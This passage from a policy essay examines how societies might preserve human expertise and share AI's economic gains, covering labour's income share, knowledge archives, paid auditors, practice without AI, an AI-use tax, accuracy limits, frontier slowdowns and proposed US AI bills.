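A separate official measure of labor's share of income, which covers businesses outside farming, fell to a record low of 52.8 per cent in the second quarter of 2026 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*). *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) reports that this measure was 66.2 per cent in late 1960 and has mostly stayed between 54 and 57 per cent since 2010. Most of the fall came before ChatGPT, so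 generative AI cannot have caused that part.

Workers' total pay can rise even if their share of national income falls. If national income rises from 100 to 130 while labour's share falls from 60 to 53 per cent, total pay rises from 60 to about 69. Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, said in November that AI had displaced relatively few workers so far, according to Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026). Barr thinks who benefits depends on competition. If AI becomes "a cheap and ubiquitous commodity", small businesses and their customers will share the gains, but if a few companies dominate, most of the gains will go to their owners. In a July speech published by the Federal Reserve (2026), Barr also asked whether AI would give more people valuable skills or reinforce advantages that a small group already has.

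A shift from wages to profits could also leave governments with less money for repairs. In 2024 the US government collected about $1.7 trillion in payroll taxes and $0.5 trillion in corporate income tax. If wages were taxed at 30 per cent and profits at 20 per cent, moving 1 per cent of national income from wages to profits would reduce the government's revenue by about $33 billion a year, unless it changed the rates.

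Past experience of compensation is discouraging. Most economists think trade with China made the United States richer overall, but it destroyed many factory jobs. Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2013) found that in the hardest-hit areas, extra government payments replaced only about a tenth of lost household income. Very little of that came from the programme Congress had created for workers displaced by trade.

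Alaska did better because it set its rule early. In 1976, a year before oil began flowing through its main pipeline, voters amended the state constitution to put at least a quarter of mineral royalties into a permanent fund. Residents have received a yearly dividend since 1982. But the constitution protects only the fund's capital, and in 2016 the governor halved the dividend to help fill a budget gap. An AI fund would need similar protection for both its capital and its payments.

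### Why markets pay too little

Even a rich company has little reason to pay for knowledge that everyone can use. The MIT Stone Center gives the example of an engineer who diagnoses a rare software bug. Fixing the bug helps the engineer's company, but writing up the solution mostly helps strangers. If the write-up costs the company $300 of the engineer's time and saves 1,000 strangers $50 each, it is worth $50,000 to them, but the company gets almost none of that. As Kallel and El Louadi point out, markets underpaid for this kind of knowledge long before AI. AI makes the problem worse because an engineer who gets the fix from a chatbot may have nothing to write up.

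Oversight has the same problem, because a bank that trains staff to cope without AI makes the whole payments system safer but pays the full cost itself. Meng adds that competition makes restraint harder. When most firms use AI heavily, customers and managers come to expect that level of output, and a firm that spends time on training looks slow. Firms might all prefer a rule that made everyone spend that time, even though none would do it alone.

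### Sharing what people learn

Acemoglu and colleagues prove that, in their model, better sharing of human knowledge always raises long-run welfare unless the community has already lost its general knowledge for good. Better sharing spreads each person's discovery to more people and lets the community recover from a deeper loss.

The Protein Data Bank shows how cheaply this can work. Scientists have deposited protein structures there since 1971, and leading journals will not publish a new structure until it is in the bank. In 2019, US agencies awarded the American branch $34.5 million for five years, about $7 million a year. DeepMind trained AlphaFold on about 170,000 of the structures.

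The proof also assumes that sharing takes no resources and does not make AI advice more accurate. A public archive of doctors' difficult cases would break the second assumption. It would teach other doctors, but it would also train AI to give better advice, which would leave doctors with less reason to work through such cases themselves. Sharing would probably still help, but the proof would no longer guarantee it.

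Most countries can build such archives without waiting for an international agreement, which Kallel and El Louadi consider the archives' main advantage. They suggest giving people free access to AI in return for data or corrections, and rewarding contributions that others have checked. Such a scheme would need strict quality checks, or people would submit AI-written material to earn the reward. A country could instead use other countries' archives for free, but Kallel and El Louadi warn that it might then import general knowledge while losing the people who could judge and apply it.

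### Paying people to check

Paying peer reviewers seems to speed up their reports more than it improves them. Chetty, Saez and Sándor (2014) ran an experiment with 1,500 reviewers at an economics journal and offered some of them $100 for reporting within four weeks. Those offered the money reported faster, but the offer had little effect on how many agreed to review or on the quality of their reports.

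The cost would be small. Aczel and colleagues (2021) valued the time that US reviewers gave in 2020 at more than $1.5 billion, less than 0.01 per cent of GDP. Finding competent people is harder. Training them takes years, which is why Nguyen would fund evaluation before screening.

It also matters who pays the auditors. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors routinely reported readings just below the legal limit. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid the auditors from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report that pollution was within the limit when it was not, and the factories cut their pollution.

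A government could fund AI auditors in the same way, with a levy on the companies and agencies they audit. The Gujarat researchers could check whether an auditor had lied by measuring the same chimney again. An AI auditor's judgement about a benefits claim is harder to verify, so the fund would also need to test its auditors with planted errors.

### Regular practice without AI

The exams and stress tests that Meng proposes are one way to make people practise without AI. If AI doubles someone's output, working without it one day in ten reduces that output by 5 per cent. The reduction can't exceed 10 per cent, however good the AI becomes.

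Aviation offers some evidence about which skills need practice. Casner and colleagues (2014) put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and reduced the automation. The pilots could still handle the aircraft fairly well, even if they rarely flew by hand. They had more trouble keeping track of their position, deciding what to do next and recognising failed instruments. The study was small and did not test a training programme, but it suggests practice should focus on judgement rather than routine steps.

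Practicing without AI could harm patients, but doctors can avoid this by recording their own decision before they see the AI's. The benefits office could do the same. Keeping 250 caseworkers, the minimum in the earlier example, at $100,000 each would cost $25 million a year, or $25 for each of the office's million claims. If they spent a fifth of their time deciding claims by hand, they could handle about 50,000 a year and compare the results with the AI's before sending any letters. Whenever the two disagreed, either the caseworker would learn something or the office would find a mistake by the AI.

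The main danger is that practice becomes a formality, because a caseworker who knows the AI's answer will follow in a minute may not think hard. Managers could reduce this danger by sometimes withholding the AI's answer until a colleague has also decided the claim.

### AI that helps people think

Some AI tools teach people instead of doing the work for them. Kestin and colleagues (2025) gave 194 Harvard physics students some lessons in class and others at home with an AI tutor that guided them step by step. The students learnt more than twice as much from the tutor as in class, and in less time. Wang and colleagues (2024) tested an AI assistant that suggested explanations and questions to 900 human tutors while they taught 1,800 school pupils. Pupils whose tutors had the assistant were 4 percentage points more likely to master a topic. The assistant cost about $20 per tutor per year.

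These results do not show that most people would choose such tools, and someone with a deadline usually wants an answer rather than a question. The Harvard students also took their tests right after the lessons, so the study did not measure how much they remembered a year later.

To tell the two kinds of AI apart, Meng proposes that a tool supports people's skills if they can do the task better unaided after using it than they could before. A ministry could write this test into its contracts. It would test its staff without AI before they started using the tool and again six months later, and pay the supplier less if the staff's scores had fallen. Suppliers would then have a reason to sell tools that help staff learn.

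### A tax on AI use

A tax would make people pay for harm they now ignore. Suppose an hour of AI use is worth $20 to a firm but costs everyone else $25 in lost shared skill and a higher risk of a crisis. With a $25 tax, the firm would not use AI for that hour, but it would still use AI for an hour worth $40.

Meng's tax has three parts, which cover the added risk of a crisis, the loss of people who can check AI's work for everyone's benefit, and the pressure on competitors to use more AI. It should rise in calm periods, when people rely on AI more heavily, and when fewer companies supply the AI. Bank regulators similarly make banks build up capital during booms. But it is hard to persuade voters to accept a higher tax when nothing has gone wrong.

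Meng's model does not estimate the right tax rate, and a tax authority could not observe the dependence on AI that the tax is meant to discourage. Meng would approximate dependence by how much people use AI. But a student who asks AI to explain a proof may use as much computing as one who asks it to write the proof, so the tax would fall as heavily on learning with AI as on having it do the work. The model also leaves out benefits to people other than the user, such as those from a published cure. Firms could avoid some of the tax by running freely available models on their own computers.

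The tax would help pay for repairs but probably could not cover everything. The $330 billion needed for evaluation is about 44 per cent of Wachter and Wachter's estimate of the AI industry's capital spending in 2026. A tax that raises a lot of money has also probably not changed behaviour much, because a large fall in AI use would leave little to tax. Ordinary taxes on profits would be a simpler way to fund repairs.

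### Limits on accuracy

Acemoglu and colleagues derive a more radical remedy for cases where general knowledge can disappear completely. A regulator would first suspend AI advice, so that people had to learn for themselves and rebuild that knowledge. It would then restore the advice but permanently limit its accuracy by adding random errors. A society that still had enough general knowledge could skip the suspension.

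When a regulator adds noise with precision κ to advice with precision τ, the precision that people receive is

1/(1/τ + 1/κ).

In the earlier example with a community of a million and an elasticity of 5, the best precision is about 1.2. To reduce an AI's precision from 6 to 1.2, the regulator would add noise with a precision of 1.5. The AI's own estimate would then be right 73 per cent of the time instead of 99 per cent. A hospital would find it very hard to defend doing this to its patients, even if later generations benefited.

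In the same example, the suspension would let a community that had lost 99.9 per cent of its general knowledge recover nearly all of it within seven cohorts. But people in the model can relearn at once, and only long-run welfare counts. The model therefore leaves out any harm during a suspension of finite length, such as the harm to people who would wait decades for accurate diagnoses.

Kallel and El Louadi consider the remedy politically infeasible. No company wants to make its product worse, and a country that forced companies to do so would lose business to others. Regulators would also struggle to define accuracy, since the same system may be excellent at diagnosing infections and poor at choosing doses. This objection is persuasive for general AI, particularly when anyone can download a capable model. Kallel and El Louadi concede that it is weaker within a profession, because regulators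 already restrict how doctors and lawyers give advice.

Requiring doctors to record their own diagnosis first would do much of what Acemoglu and colleagues want without making the advice worse.

### Slowing development

Governments and companies could also give oversight more time. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that makes AI more capable.

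The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the training delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Anthropic's smaller research projects and its rivals' work are continuing. Six weeks of work on security could still prevent a theft or an accident. But training an experienced caseworker takes two years, so the delay does almost nothing for the rest of society's ability to govern AI.

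A longer slowdown would need rules that bind every leading company. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), published in Transformer, compares three proposals before the US Congress. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

| Proposal | What distinguishes it |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
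| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Puts government evaluators inside AI companies, makes developers liable for unintended actions that harm others, and lets the government limit how fast capabilities grow |

The SAFE AI Act goes furthest because it would cover models that companies use internally but never release. Liability would also make developers pay for some of the harm that market prices don't reflect. However, most of the Act's measures would take 18 months to start, and a US law would not bind developers in China. The new regulator would need experts who could challenge the companies' own, so Congress would have to fund salaries high enough to attract them. None of the three proposals would stop a benefits office from dismissing its last caseworkers.

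### Does growth strengthen institutions?

A more optimistic view is that growth will repair much of the damage without special policies. The economist Benjamin Friedman argues in *The Moral Consequences of Economic Growth* (2005) that people become more tolerant, generous and committed to democracy when their living standards rise. They compare themselves with their own past as well as with their neighbours, so someone who is clearly better off than ten years ago worries less about other people getting ahead. When incomes stagnate, people defend what they have. Friedman acknowledges that the Great Depression was an exception in the United States, where it led to broader social protection.

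The argument holds only if most people's incomes rise. If AI raised average American income by 30 per cent but left the typical household no better off, the result, by Friedman's reasoning, would be resentment rather than generosity. Labour's falling share of income is a reason to worry about this outcome, though it does not show that it has happened.

Richer countries tend to be more democratic, but that may not be because they are rich. Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues (2008) compared countries with their own past and found no sign that growth made them more democratic. Przeworski and Limongi (1997) found that between 1950 and 1990, no democracy fell in a country richer than Argentina had been in 1975. So wealth may do more to protect democratic institutions than to create them.

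Better evidence that institutions cause growth comes from Acemoglu, Naidu, Restrepo and Robinson (2019), who studied democratisation in about 175 countries from 1960 to 2010. Countries often become democratic after a recession, when some recovery is likely anyway, so the economists compared them with countries whose GDP had followed a similar path. They also used regional waves of democratisation, which are less likely to result from a single country's economy. Their estimated gain of 20 per cent, cited earlier, took about 25 years to appear, and investment, schooling and health seemed to contribute to it.

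If losing democracy costs a country as much as gaining it adds, the loss could outweigh a large benefit from AI. A country that gained 8.3 per cent from AI, as in the substantial scenario, but lost the 20 per cent that democracy had added would end up about 10 per cent poorer. Losing governing capacity is not the same as a coup, so this calculation shows only that the economic stakes could be large. That possibility gives even people who care only about income a reason to spend part of the gains on courts, auditors and a competent civil service.

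### What money can repair, and when

Money can repair damage later if enough people remain who know what to rebuild and have the power to do it. The table applies this condition to the main kinds of damage.

| Damage | Could money repair it later? | What has to happen first | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchecked research papers | Mostly, though others may already have relied on false results | Keep enough competent reviewers | Research funders and journals |
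| Declining professional skill | Yes, over years, if experts remain to teach | Set a minimum number of experts and give them regular practice | Employers and professional regulators |
| Solutions that never became public | Only partly, because people forget them | Require or reward publication | Employers, funders and AI companies |
| Income lost by workers | Yes, if they can enforce payment | Put the right to payment into law | Legislatures and courts |
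| Dependence on one AI system | Slowly, while people still need its services | Keep a second way of providing the service | Ministries and large companies |
| Loss of citizens' political influence | Probably not, since those with the money would have to give up power | Protect independent courts, elections and the right to challenge decisions | Legislatures, courts and voters |
| Loss of control over the most capable AI | Perhaps not at all | Show that people can control a model before they depend on it | AI companies and governments, acting together |

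No one can say exactly when these repairs would stop working in a country, so the cheapest protection is to keep some experts in every important field. The benefits office would need some experienced caseworkers to rebuild, but a dozen would be enough to do it slowly.

The US federal government still gets most of its revenue from taxes on individuals' incomes and wages, so legislatures would also find it easier to guarantee people a share of the gains now than after AI has replaced most of their work.
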